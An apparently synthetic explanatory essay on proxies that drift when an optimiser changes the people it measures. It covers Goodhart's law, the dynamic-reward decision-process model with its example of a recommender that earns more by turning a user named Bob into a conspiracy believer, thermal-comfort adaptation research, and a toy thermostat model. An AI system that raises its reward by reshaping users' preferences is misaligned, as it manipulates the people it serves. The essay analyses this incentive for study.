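# Reward proxies that drift as the optimised system changes the people being measured

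## Fixed proxies and proxies that move

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers care about. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, and governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. Many proxies come from people's reactions. A video service counts clicks, a taxi firm collects star ratings, and an office building manager may ask occupants to vote on whether they feel too warm or too cold. An optimiser is anything that adjusts its actions to increase such a number, such as a head teacher, a heating controller or a machine-learning program. A difficulty arises when the optimiser's actions also change how the people being measured feel, judge or answer. The proxy then moves during optimisation, because people's responses depend partly on what the optimiser has already done.

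Economists know the general hazard of pursuing a proxy as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, he remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was discussing monetary targets, where statistical relationships had broken down most severely for the quantities the authorities had chosen to control. In *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalls the remark as a humorous, throwaway line. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A measure tracks its purpose under ordinary behaviour, but there are usually several ways to raise it, and some of them do nothing for the purpose. Pressure to raise the measure favours whichever way is easiest.

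### Four ways a score can part from its purpose

A walking app might award points for steps as a proxy for health. Step counts don't measure strength, sleep or diet, so a user can collect points without getting healthier. The proxy is fixed because its scoring rule does not depend on how the app has changed the user, so a thousand steps earn the same points in the first week and the fiftieth.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a small calculation to show how pursuing a fixed proxy can do harm. Suppose that the true value of a situation is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimiser maximises x alone. If it starts from x = 3 and y = 3, with a total value of 6, it moves everything into happiness and ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a total of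 only 4.25. The best feasible total is about 6.64, with both quantities at about 3.32. A fixed proxy need not do damage, though. If the optimiser starts from x = 2 and y = 2, with a total of 4, it ends at the same 4.25, a slight improvement. In principle, the problem can be fixed by finding a way to measure beauty and including it in the score, so that the optimiser moves to the best point.

A café that plans its menu from last month's orders has a different problem. Soup sells well in January and hardly at all in July, so a menu fitted to winter orders fails in summer. This is a moving proxy, meaning one whose scoring rule or target value changes over time, for whatever reason. Here the reason lies outside the café, which has no hand in the weather, and the café can keep up by looking at its orders more often. (Adaptive standards for indoor comfort, which tie the target temperature to recent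 outdoor weather, make a similar allowance.)

People can also game a measure without changing what they want. Suppose an employer screens job applications with software that counts phrases from the advertisement. Once applicants learn this, they paste the phrases in. Their skills and their wish for the job have not changed, but the score no longer reflects their skills. A work sample is harder to fake, so it restores much of the link between score and skills.

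Suppose a music service scores each song by whether the listener plays it to the end. Short, loud songs do slightly better at first, so the service plays more of them. After a year, the listener has lost patience with anything slow and gladly finishes the loud songs. The count of finished songs has gone up, and it correctly records what the listener now enjoys. But a year ago the same listener would have finished far fewer of the songs on this playlist. This is called induced drift, movement in a proxy caused by the system's own effect on the people being measured.

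Induced drift differs from the problems of the walking app, the café and the employer because measuring today's people better would not remove it. Suppose a music service could measure exactly how much a listener would enjoy any song today. It would still have to select a year of music, and that selection would partly determine the listener's tastes at the end of the year. A measurement taken today would rank the possible years of music by the listener's current tastes, while one taken at the end of the year would rank them by the tastes the year had produced. Both measurements would be accurate, but their rankings could disagree, and someone would have to decide which ranking counts because the data can't settle it.

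Measuring more often does not supply it either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that a person whom a system has already changed may, when asked again, say they want to stay that way. A forecast of how tastes would respond to each playlist is more useful, since it at least shows what is at stake, but it only produces a longer list of rankings. Carroll and colleagues assume from the start that the designer knows every way the person might come to evaluate things and how each arises, and the difficulty remains even then.

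No one has an instrument that can look past a listener's current tastes to what the listener really wants, by a standard that no playlist could alter. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to reach such a standard. The designer could correct people's answers for every bias, but this requires a complete model of human bias, and earlier theoretical work found that learning such a model is impossible in general. Or the designer could question people when they are fully informed, impartial and calm, but nobody can arrange those conditions. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that each person has a single standard of this kind. Their argument does not prove that none exists, but anyone building a system now has no way to measure it.

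### Forerunners

The idea that measuring or steering people changes what is being measured is much older than recommendation software. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. This principle, known as Campbell's law, mainly covers gaming. For instance, police forces under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes could delay recording complaints until they had solved them.

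The economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical model estimated under one policy will give misleading forecasts of another policy's effects, because people adapt their decisions to the policy they live under. In this argument, known as the Lucas critique, people change their plans, but their underlying aims can stay the same.

Induced drift is closer to what the philosopher Ian Hacking calls the "looping effect", in which a classification changes the people it classifies and they, in turn, change the classification. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006) gives the example of multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. Patients at first had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and the larger number then became part of the standard set of symptoms. Hacking calls such people moving targets. The psychiatrists were not maximising a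 score, however, and asking what an optimiser inside such a loop should maximise requires a more exact description of the loop.

### The dynamic-reward model

Carroll and colleagues provide one by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model in machine learning of a system that acts step by step. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set S of states that the world can be in and a set A of actions. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′), which stays the same throughout, scores each step. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

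The dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP in the literature) adds a fifth part, a set Θ of evaluative states that the person can be in. Each member of it, written θ, takes in whatever affects how the person would evaluate things at that moment, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Two of the old parts then change:

- The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). One action can alter the world, the person, or both at once.
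- In place of a single reward function there is a family of them, one R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ, so that the same step can earn a high score from a person in one evaluative state and a low score from the same person in another.

A fixed proxy belongs to the special case with only one θ, which is an ordinary decision process. To separate induced drift from drift with outside causes, Carroll and colleagues compare the system with a policy of doing nothing. The inaction baseline is how θ would have developed under that policy. The system has influenced a listener if the probabilities of the paths θ might take differ from those under the baseline. A listener whose taste for loud music would have grown anyway shows drift without influence. The comparison assumes that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, which is debatable for a music service because it could mean silence or a random playlist.

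The model also loosely defines what counts as a change in the person. Carroll and colleagues informally define R_θ as whatever the best available method for learning rewards would infer from the person in state θ. Someone who has just eaten breakfast will give a second breakfast a low rating, and a method that cannot distinguish fullness from a change of taste will infer a new reward function. They accept this as a limitation of working with existing methods.

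### Bob and the conspiracy content

The main example in Carroll and colleagues concerns a man called Bob and a system that can, at each step, either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing the content puts Bob into an "influenced" state, in which he believes in conspiracies. Doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state, where he also begins. The world outside Bob never changes, so the whole example comes down to two actions and two reward functions:

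| Who evaluates the step | System shows the content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced Bob | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of rewards, with each step scored by Bob as he is at that step. The first showing earns −100 because natural Bob still judges it, and every later showing earns 100. Showing the content at every step therefore earns 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten, while doing nothing earns 20, 30 and 100. So by this measure, the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The arithmetic is correct and the scores are accurate, since influenced Bob really does value the content at 100.

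The two Bobs disagree completely when each judges the whole ten steps instead. Under natural Bob's reward function, always showing the content is worth −1,000 and never showing it is worth +100, while under influenced Bob's the values are +1,000 and −1,000. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under every reachable reward function. A reward function is reachable if at least one policy gives it some chance of arising. Both of Bob's reward functions are reachable because the system can produce either with one action.

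The definition of normative ambiguity assumes less than the running total does. Adding natural Bob's −100 to influenced Bob's +100 assumes that both score on the same scale, and it is hard to say what would justify that. Normative ambiguity requires only that each reward function, taken alone, ranks a different policy first. Induced drift does not always produce this ambiguity. If influenced Bob, despite his new beliefs, still scored doing nothing above being shown more of the content, one policy would be best for both natural and influenced Bob, and the system could follow it without anyone having to choose between them.

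The model allows Bob's evaluative state to be treated as one more fact about the world, with a single reward function that takes it into account, but this does little to resolve the puzzle. If the function scores each step by Bob's state at that step, it is the same as the running total and keeps the incentive to convert him. Otherwise, someone must choose how the function uses his state, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidates.

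Most people will feel that natural Bob should win. Carroll and colleagues test this intuition with a second example, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores the nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores it at +100 and wants more nudges, including at times when she will be tired and won't welcome them. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's, yet many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana. A rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will go against intuition in one of them. One could object that the numbers are incomplete, and that the rewards should include whatever makes conspiracy content worse than exercise. Carroll and colleagues concede part of this, but reply that in practice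 rewards have to come from what people express, and two people in Bob's and Diana's positions could express the same rewards.

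## Thermal comfort: a standard that moves with the people it serves

Indoor temperature is a better-documented case than a music playlist because building scientists have spent half a century recording it while asking people how warm they feel. People usually answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot), and their average vote is a proxy for comfort. A group's comfort temperature is the temperature at which its average vote is neutral, and a building manager who wants few complaints will aim for it. Engineers long assumed that this temperature was the same everywhere for people wearing the same clothes and doing the same work. Surveys in real buildings suggest that it also depends on the temperatures people have been living in, including those chosen by whoever runs the air conditioning.

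### Fanger's formula

The Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger published the standard way of predicting thermal votes in 1970. His Predicted Mean Vote, or PMV, estimates the average vote of a large group from six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces (which exchange heat with the body by radiation), air speed and humidity. The other two, clothing insulation and metabolic rate, describe the person. Clothing insulation is measured in clo; light summer clothes are about 0.5 clo and winter clothes about 1.0. Metabolic rate is the heat a body produces per square metre of skin, which is about 58 watts per square metre, or 1 met, for an average person sitting still.

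The calculation is a heat balance. It works out how much heat a person would lose to the room if their skin temperature and sweating stayed at the levels that go with comfort, and subtracts this from the heat their body produces. The difference, L, is the heat the body has to get rid of by some further adjustment, or has to make up for if L is negative. With M for the metabolic rate in watts per square metre, the predicted vote is

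PMV = (0.303 e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

Office work runs at about 1.2 met, which makes M about 70 and the bracket about 0.05. A surplus of ten watts per square metre therefore raises the predicted vote by about half a point, halfway from neutral to slightly warm. Fanger added a second curve that turns the predicted vote into a predicted percentage of dissatisfied people. It gives 20% at a vote of plus or minus 0.85, 10% at plus or minus 0.5, and 5% even at zero, because people in the same room disagree about what is comfortable.

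Fanger built the formula on experiments in climate chambers, where the experimenter set the temperature and the clothing, and nobody could open a window or take off a jumper. Standards based on such work treat occupants as "passive recipients of thermal stimuli" (de Dear and Brager, 2001, *The adaptive model of thermal comfort and energy conservation*). PMV has no input for last month's weather, the office someone worked in before, or what they expect of a building. Two people with the same six inputs get the same predicted vote, even if one has spent ten years in rooms at 20 °C and the other in rooms at 28 °C. A history of warm or cold rooms can therefore shift a target taken from PMV only by changing what people wear.

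Fanger meant the formula for the artificial climates of air-conditioned buildings, and it was later extended to every kind of building. It is still in wide official use. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) cites a 2025 edition of ISO 7730, the international PMV standard.

### A comfort temperature that follows the weather

The main rival to PMV is the adaptive comfort model, which lets the comfort temperature vary with the temperatures people have recently experienced. Its roots are in field surveys. In 1975 the British researcher Michael Humphreys reviewed 36 of them from around the world and found people comfortable at indoor temperatures spread over more than 13 °C. In 2004 the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE) wrote an adaptive rule into Standard 55, its standard for indoor thermal conditions. For naturally ventilated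 buildings, where occupants control the windows, the rule is:

comfort temperature = 0.31 × prevailing mean outdoor temperature + 17.8 °C

The prevailing mean is an average of daily outdoor temperatures over the previous 7 to 30 days, and the rule covers prevailing means from 10 °C to 33.5 °C. Around the comfort temperature the standard draws two bands. Within about 2.5 °C either side it expects 90% of occupants to find the room acceptable, and within about 3.5 °C it expects 80%. A mild spring and a hot summer then give very different targets:

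| Prevailing outdoor mean | Comfort temperature | 90% acceptable | 80% acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 22.5 °C | 20.0 to 25.0 °C | 19.0 to 26.0 °C |
| 30 °C | 27.1 °C | 24.6 to 29.6 °C | 23.6 to 30.6 °C |

A room at 23 °C is close to ideal in the spring case but too cold in the summer case, even for the wider band.

Adaptation can work in three ways. Behavioural adaptation changes the body's heat balance, as when people shed a layer, open a window or take a siesta. Physiological adaptation changes the body's own response, as when people sweat more after weeks of working in the heat. Psychological adaptation changes how people perceive and react to the same sensation, because they have grown used to it or no longer expect anything else. PMV covers part of behavioural adaptation, since its inputs include clothing and air speed, but it leaves out physiological and psychological adaptation.

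The evidence behind the ASHRAE rule comes mainly from *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference* (de Dear and Brager, 1998), which collected nearly 21,000 sets of votes and measurements from 160 buildings on four continents. De Dear and Brager asked other researchers for raw data files so that they could estimate clothing insulation consistently and include the insulation of the chair. For each building, they grouped the readings into half-degree steps, fitted a straight line to the average vote at each step, and defined the comfort temperature as the point where the line crossed zero. They excluded buildings with too few votes or too steady a temperature for a reliable line, which left 63 centrally heated or air-conditioned buildings and 36 naturally ventilated ones.

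Occupants of the centrally controlled buildings were about twice as sensitive to temperature. One degree of warming raised their average vote by 0.51 points, against 0.27 in the naturally ventilated buildings. The range of temperatures acceptable to 80% of people was 4.1 °C wide in the centrally controlled buildings and 6.9 °C wide in the naturally ventilated ones, and half of 6.9 gives the 3.5 °C in the standard. Few of the surveys included a direct question about whether the temperature was acceptable, so de Dear and Brager derived these ranges by assuming Fanger's curve, in which 20% of people are dissatisfied at an average vote of 0.85. In the surveys that did include the question, about 80% of occupants said yes, and it made little difference whether the building met the comfort zone in the standard of the time.

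In centrally controlled buildings, PMV predicted the comfort temperature to within about 0.1 °C on average, once the analysis allowed for "neutral" not always being the sensation people preferred. People in hot climates preferred to feel slightly cooler than neutral, and people in cold climates slightly warmer, by about one degree at the extremes. In naturally ventilated buildings, comfort temperatures rose with the outdoor temperature about twice as steeply as PMV predicted from people's clothing and the air speed, so lighter clothes and moving air explained about half of the effect. De Dear and Brager attributed the other half to psychological adaptation by elimination, because laboratory studies had found little sign of physiological adaptation at ordinary indoor temperatures. However, they could have missed another cause, and the unexplained half would also include any errors in estimating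 what people wore or how active they were.

### Outdoor weather or indoor exposure?

So far the target has moved with the weather, as the café's soup sales did. Two decades later, *Nudging the Adaptive Thermal Comfort Model* (Parkinson, de Dear and Brager, 2020) found evidence of a cause inside the building. It repeated the analysis on a larger dataset of 60,321 office records, of which 15,203 came from the earlier database. The rule for naturally ventilated buildings held up fairly well. Comfort temperature rose by 0.28 °C for each degree of outdoor warming, close to the original 0.31, although the whole line was somewhat higher, largely because the new data included many warm Asian buildings. Comfort temperatures in Asia were one or two degrees above those in Western buildings at similar outdoor temperatures.

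They then replaced the outdoor temperature with the average temperature measured inside each building. The table gives R squared, the share of the variation in comfort temperatures that a straight line accounts for:

| Type of building | Predicting from outdoor temperature | Predicting from mean indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Air-conditioned | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Mixed-mode (windows and air conditioning) | 0.53 | 0.97 |
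| Naturally ventilated | 0.44 | 0.98 |

The indoor line also had the same slope in all three types of building. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that people adapt mainly to the temperatures they live in indoors. On this reading, outdoor temperature predicts comfort temperature in naturally ventilated buildings because the indoor temperature follows it, but predicts it badly in air-conditioned buildings because the thermostat controls the indoor temperature. This fits earlier fieldwork by Rupp and colleagues in Brazilian mixed-mode offices, where comfort temperatures followed the weather during natural ventilation but hardly did so when the air conditioning was on.

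If they are right, an air-conditioned building is a case of induced drift. Its managers pick a temperature, and the occupants get used to it and then vote for roughly that temperature.

The very high R squared values are weaker evidence for this than they look. A fitted line passes through the average of the data, so a building's comfort temperature is roughly its mean indoor temperature minus the ratio of its mean vote to the line's slope. If a building averages 26 °C, the mean vote is +0.3 and each degree adds 0.3 to the vote, its comfort temperature is 25 °C. When the mean vote is close to neutral, the comfort temperature must be close to the mean indoor temperature. An R squared of 0.96 or more therefore mostly reflects the fact that people voted close to neutral in nearly all of these buildings, although some were much warmer than others. The fixed occupant that PMV assumes could stay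 close to neutral across those temperatures only by changing clothes or air speed. But we can't tell from the R squared how the match between people and buildings came about.

The comparison with outdoor temperature was also uneven. The indoor readings were taken where people were voting, often over only a few days, while the outdoor figures were monthly means. For about a quarter of the full database, the outdoor figures were long-run climate averages.

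### Offices that people have adapted to

The circle matters most when someone uses the votes to write a standard. According to Parkinson and colleagues, offices in the United States and Australia typically run at about 22 °C all year. In summer, this is colder than even a setting based on PMV would be. For people in light summer clothes, the PMV comfort zone in Standard 55 is centred on about 25.5 °C and extends to 27 °C.

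One could ask the occupants of such offices what temperature suits them and build the answer into a rule. Parkinson and colleagues warn against it, because the comfort temperatures in their air-conditioned sample came from people who had already adapted to overcooling. Suppose that a country cools its offices to 22 °C, surveys the staff, finds a comfort temperature of 22.5 °C and makes that the standard. The next survey will then find people comfortable at about 22.5 °C. Each survey will seem to confirm the standard, yet if the offices had started at 25 °C, the same procedure might have settled near 25 °C. (A controller that adjusts itself to votes week by week would go round the same loop much faster.)

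But people adapt only partly to overcooling. The US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, found that many of its offices were well below the best summer temperature and that 61% of the people using them felt too cold. Votes like these would raise the temperature set by a survey-based standard and break the feedback loop. The warning therefore applies to discomfort that people have stopped noticing or have dressed for, and nobody can tell from the votes alone how much of it there is.

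To escape the problem, Parkinson and colleagues return to the older PMV model and recommend summer set-points within its comfort zone, between 24 °C and 27 °C. They argue that comfort follows exposure, yet they base the target on a formula that ignores exposure. They also advise moving towards the target in small steps over a couple of weeks, since a sudden jump of up to five degrees would bring complaints before people had time to adjust. This choice of target is reasonable, but it depends on giving more weight to chamber subjects and energy savings than to what staff at 22 °C currently say.

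### Moving across the Huai River

Adaptation can be seen more directly in people who move between warm and cold buildings, and many people in China have done so. Since the 1950s, national policy has provided district heating, piped from central plants, to cities north of the Huai River but not to those further south. Winter field measurements in northern homes range from about 19 to 24 °C, while homes in unheated southern cities such as Shanghai and Chongqing are typically at 8 to 14 °C.

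For *Indoor climate experience, migration, and thermal comfort expectation in buildings*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018) surveyed people online over two winters and analysed 4,411 responses, mostly from people in their twenties. They compared lifelong northerners, lifelong southerners and people who had moved in either direction. Lifelong northerners rated their homes as thermally neutral on average, while lifelong southerners rated theirs as slightly cool. When half of the "unclear" answers were counted as comfortable, 71% of the northerners and 60% of the southerners were comfortable. That 11-point gap is small given a temperature difference of around ten degrees.

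Northerners who moved south adapted more slowly than southerners who moved north. Among northerners who had lived in the south for less than a year, 30.4% were comfortable. The share was higher among those who had stayed longer and reached 58.9% among those who had been there more than four years, almost the same as for lifelong southerners. Among southerners who had moved north, the share was between 72.5% and 82.6% however long they had lived there, with no clear trend.

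Luo and colleagues think this happens because expectations rise quickly and fall slowly, and they compare it to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. A simpler explanation for much of the evidence is that a 20 °C room is easy for anyone to tolerate, so a newcomer from the south can be comfortable there without adapting, while a 10 °C room is hard on a newcomer from anywhere. The comfort percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

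Another measure gives some support to the expectations account. For each group, Luo and colleagues calculated how often people who reported a given sensation, such as "cool", also said they were uncomfortable. They added up these rates and divided the sum by the same sum for all respondents to get a "demand factor", which was 1.13 for lifelong northerners and 0.80 for lifelong southerners. Among people who called their homes cool, about 65% of the lifelong northerners were uncomfortable, compared with 52% of the lifelong southerners. Southerners who moved north became about as demanding as the lifelong northerners within a year. Northerners who moved south became less demanding gradually and still did not fully accept the cold after four years.

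Southerners who had moved north also rated their old homes as less comfortable than people still living in the south rated theirs, with average scores of −0.42 and +0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3. This resembles the disagreement between natural Bob and influenced Bob, in that two groups judged similar rooms by different standards. However, the people who left may have disliked the cold from the start, and Luo and colleagues suspect that people remember discomfort as worse than it was once they have better conditions to compare it with.

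The study's design limits what it can show. Respondents gave general impressions of a whole winter, and those who had moved rated their earlier homes from memory. Nobody measured the temperature in any respondent's home. The study compared 106 northerners in their first year in the south with 216 different northerners who had stayed for more than four years, and those who couldn't bear the cold may have gone home before reaching four years. The researchers also left out southern residents with radiators or underfloor heating, to keep the contrast between regions clear. If northerners who never got used to the cold were the most likely to install such heating, leaving them out would make northerners look better adapted than they are. An earlier paper, *The dynamics of thermal comfort expectations* (Luo, de Dear and colleagues, 2016), reports the same asymmetry, but it uses the same survey,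 so it doesn't count as a replication.

### Does exposure cause the change?

The surveys agree that people tend to be comfortable at temperatures close to those around them. This would be induced drift only if the building had changed which temperatures people find comfortable. People may also run their buildings at temperatures they already like.

Comfort researchers usually predict votes from temperature, which treats the vote as a response to the room. But someone who feels too warm may turn down the thermostat, switch on a fan or open a window, and then the temperature is a response to the vote. In most buildings both happen at once. Researchers can fit a line in either direction to the same data, and the two lines differ whenever the points are scattered. In a case study in *Causal Thinking*, Sun, Schiavon and colleagues (2024) found that the two lines gave different comfort temperatures,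 and that the range of suitable temperatures was 10 °C narrower when they predicted temperature from votes. They suggest that the narrower range may show what people choose when they have real control, and the wider one what they put up with.

The same ambiguity appears in a recent field study, *Adaptive resilience of indoor thermal comfort in a mixed-mode office* (Bavaresco, Loeser and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 21 people in an office in Florianópolis in southern Brazil through 2023, an unusually hot year, and collected 1,786 sets of answers. They compared days hotter than the ten-year average for the season with cooler days. On hotter days people wore less, by about a quarter of a clo in autumn and spring. To check for changes beyond clothing, the researchers used standard effective temperature, an index that combines all six of Fanger's inputs into one equivalent temperature.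 When they predicted votes from this index, the neutral point was 1.12 °C lower on hotter days, the opposite of what the adaptive model would suggest. When they predicted the index from votes, the neutral point was 0.12 °C higher. A single hot day is a poor test of slow adaptation, so the result is only weak evidence against the adaptive model. But it shows that the choice of regression alone can create or remove a shift of a degree, about as large as the difference between Asian and Western buildings in the 2020 analysis.

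The Huai River heating policy offers a way to avoid this problem, since residents didn't set it. *Causal effects estimation* (2025) uses regression discontinuity to compare cities just north and just south of the Huai River line, assuming they differ in little except district heating. The heating made rooms 4.3 °C warmer and raised the average thermal vote by 0.6 points, or about 0.14 points per degree. That is roughly half the sensitivity that de Dear and Brager found within naturally ventilated buildings and little more than a quarter of what they found in centrally controlled ones.

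We would expect a muted response like this if people adjust to the temperature they live with. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different countries and populations, and thicker clothing south of the river could account for much of the gap. Indoor temperature and satisfaction could be positively or negatively correlated in the data, and *Causal effects estimation* draws no conclusion about whether warmer rooms would leave people more satisfied, which is the question that matters most to a building manager.

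A person who puts on a jumper changes the room's effect on their body without changing how warm they like to feel. To separate the two, Parkinson and colleagues repeated their analysis with standard effective temperature in place of air temperature. In naturally ventilated buildings, the rise in comfort temperature per degree outdoors fell from 0.28 to 0.18, which means that clothing, air speed and humidity accounted for about a third of the adaptive effect. In air-conditioned buildings, the link with the weather disappeared. The 1998 analysis had put the behavioural share in naturally ventilated buildings at about half. Either estimate leaves a sizeable remainder, which could include changed expectations, control over windows and fans, differences between populations and measurement error. Parkinson and colleagues think personal control is a plausible cause but had no data to test it.

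The strongest evidence against a deeper change in people comes from preferred-temperature experiments, in which one person sits in a climate chamber while the temperature is adjusted until it feels right. Fanger tested winter swimmers, workers from a refrigerated storeroom, long-term inhabitants of the tropics and control groups, and all of them chose about the same temperature. De Dear and colleagues repeated the tropical experiment with students in Singapore and got similar results. Gonzalez tested people in New Haven, Connecticut, before and after a five-day heatwave. Those who exercised preferred a warmer room afterwards, but those who rested showed no significant change. If years in the tropics don't change the temperature people prefer, then exposure has probably changed what they accept more than what they would choose.

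Chamber studies are also limited because they remove the windows, familiar clothes and expectations that go with a real building, which the adaptive model relies on. When people control their own rooms, their background does seem to affect the temperature they choose. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Amin and colleagues of a new student hall in Britain, where residents from warm climates kept their rooms 2.3 °C warmer on average than residents from cool ones. The students set these temperatures themselves, so the difference isn't just tolerance of whatever the building supplied, though their clothing may have differed too. Votes on a seven-point scale are poorly suited to showing whether such differences lie in how a room feels or only in what people expect of it.

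The evidence supports a moderate version of induced drift in thermal comfort. Buildings affect the temperatures at which people report being comfortable, and clothing and air movement account for a third to a half of this effect in naturally ventilated buildings. It is much less certain that a building changes the temperature its occupants would choose if free to do so.

### What the standards allow

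The latest edition of Standard 55, from 2023, allows the adaptive rule only in spaces that occupants control through their windows, in buildings without mechanical cooling. Air-conditioned buildings fall under PMV and related methods. In Europe, EN 15251, since replaced by EN 16798-1, used a nearly identical adaptive rule, with a slope of 0.33 and comfort temperatures about one degree higher. Parkinson and colleagues want the American rule extended to mixed-mode buildings, where comfort temperatures behaved much as they do in naturally ventilated buildings. They also want the guidelines for air-conditioned buildings loosened so that set-points can drift with the seasons.

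The present division avoids applying a moving comfort target to the buildings whose managers have the most power to shift it. An adaptive rule tied to outdoor weather avoids the circle described above, because managers can't change the weather by adjusting a thermostat. A rule tied to indoor temperature would fit the 2020 data far better, but each building's managers would then help set the standard used to judge their building.

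A controlled trial could settle much of the causal question. In 1998 de Dear and Brager called for one in which air-conditioned offices would follow an adaptive rule, letting temperatures move outside the usual 22 to 24 °C. In 2020 Parkinson and colleagues were still asking whether people in air-conditioned offices would adapt if the temperature drifted with the seasons. To separate the explanations, the trial would have to warm some offices slowly and keep similar ones at 22 °C, with the same people voting throughout and researchers recording what they wore. At the end, each person could spend an hour alone in a room where they controlled the thermostat. If the two groups had voted differently in their offices but chose the same temperature when alone, the warmer offices would have changed what people tolerated but not what they preferred.

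## What optimisation does to a target that moves

The surveys don't establish how far a building shifts its occupants' comfort temperature. A controller that follows people's votes ends up near the temperature they would have liked anyway if they adapt only a little, but it can end up many degrees away if they adapt a lot, even when every vote is honest and every adjustment is small. The model below, an illustration made for this text, shows how this happens. Its numbers don't come from any real office.

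### One office and its occupants

A controller sets the summer temperature u in an air-conditioned office whose occupants have a comfort temperature c. In each period, which we can take to be a week, c moves a fraction k of the way towards b + s·u:

next week's c = c + k(b + s·u − c)

The number s sets how far people adapt. If s is 0, the comfort temperature settles at the constant b whatever the controller does. If s is 0.5, people in a building kept one degree warmer end up with a comfort temperature half a degree higher. In the model, s can be anything from 0 to just under 1. The number k affects only how fast people adapt.

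The controller minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = (u − c)² − g·u

The first part is discomfort, which grows with the square of the gap between the setting and the comfort temperature. The second part is the energy saved, because a warmer office needs less cooling in summer, and g is the value of that saving per degree. If g is 1, one degree of warmth saves energy worth as much as the discomfort of a one-degree gap.

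At one temperature, the setting equals the comfort temperature and neither changes. This temperature satisfies u = b + s·u, so u = b/(1 − s). We call it c₀ and suppose it is 25 °C. If the controller holds any other setting u for long enough, the comfort temperature ends up at c₀ + s(u − c₀), which is a fraction s of the way from c₀ to the setting.

### Where three controllers settle

Suppose first that the controller has a fixed target, c₀, and collects no further feedback from the occupants. Its loss is (u − c₀)² − g·u. Raising the setting, u, adds discomfort at a rate of 2(u − c₀) and saves energy at a rate of g. These rates are equal at u = c₀ + g/2, and the controller stops there.

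A second controller measures the comfort temperature every week and treats the latest figure as fixed. The same calculation gives a setting of u = c + g/2. But the warmer room raises c, so the next week's setting is higher too. The setting stops rising only when c does, which requires c − c₀ = s(u − c₀). Substituting c = u − g/2 gives (1 − s)(u − c₀) = g/2, so this controller settles at g/(2(1 − s)) above c₀.

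A third controller plans for its own effect. Its calculation includes the fact that a steady setting u will eventually bring the comfort temperature to c₀ + s(u − c₀), leaving a gap of only (1 − s)(u − c₀). It therefore minimises (1 − s)²(u − c₀)² − g·u, and it settles at g/(2(1 − s)²) above c₀. (In the theory of learning systems that affect their own data, the second resting point is a stable point and the third a performative optimum.)

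With g = 1, the results in degrees are:

| Controller | Formula for setting above c₀ | Setting above c₀, s = 0.5 | Setting above c₀, s = 0.9 | Final gap from comfort, s = 0.5 | Final gap from comfort, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | g/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Re-measures each week | g/(2(1 − s)) | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plans for its effect | g/(2(1 − s)²) | 2 | 50 | 1 | 5 |

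When people adapt halfway (s = 0.5), the three settings are 25.5, 26 and 27 °C, and an office manager might not care much which controller is running. When s is 0.9, they are 25.5, 30 and 75 °C. Nobody can work at 75 °C, and the model breaks down there because it would require people to find 70 °C comfortable. In a real building, s would fall as the heat became dangerous, and the controller would stop somewhere below 75 °C. Human physiology would set that limit, because the loss doesn't include one.

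The planning controller leaves people less comfortable than the one that ignores its effect, because it takes into account the later benefit of discomfort. A one-degree gap this week saves energy and also raises the comfort temperature, which makes warmth less unpleasant in every later week. Added up over those weeks, the later benefit is s/(1 − s) degrees of extra warmth for one week, which is 1 when s is 0.5 and 9 when s is 0.9. The planning controller therefore sets a larger gap from the start and has to maintain it, since the comfort temperature would drift back towards c₀ if the gap narrowed. A planner that gave less weight to later weeks would settle somewhere between the second and third controllers.

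The planning controller has the lowest long-run loss. At s = 0.5, omitting a constant common to all three, the losses are −0.44 for the fixed target, −0.75 for weekly measurement and −1 for planning. The optimisation is correct, so anyone who thinks 75 °C is the wrong answer for s = 0.9, even for people who could adapt to it, has to object to the loss itself.

The energy term pushes the system away from c₀. With g = 0, all three controllers settle at c₀, but a re-measuring controller that starts elsewhere may take a long time to get there. Suppose an office has run at 22 °C for years, its staff have come to like 22 °C, s is 0.9 and k is 0.1. After a year of weekly measurements, a controller that optimises only for comfort will have reached about 23.2 °C.

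### A constant score

The re-measuring controller always sets the temperature g/2 above the latest comfort temperature, so the reported gap is always g/2. When s = 0.9, the setting rises from 25.5 °C to 30 °C and the comfort temperature rises from 25 °C to 29.5 °C, so the gap is half a degree every week. The comfort score is accurate throughout, but it doesn't show how far people's comfort temperature has moved.

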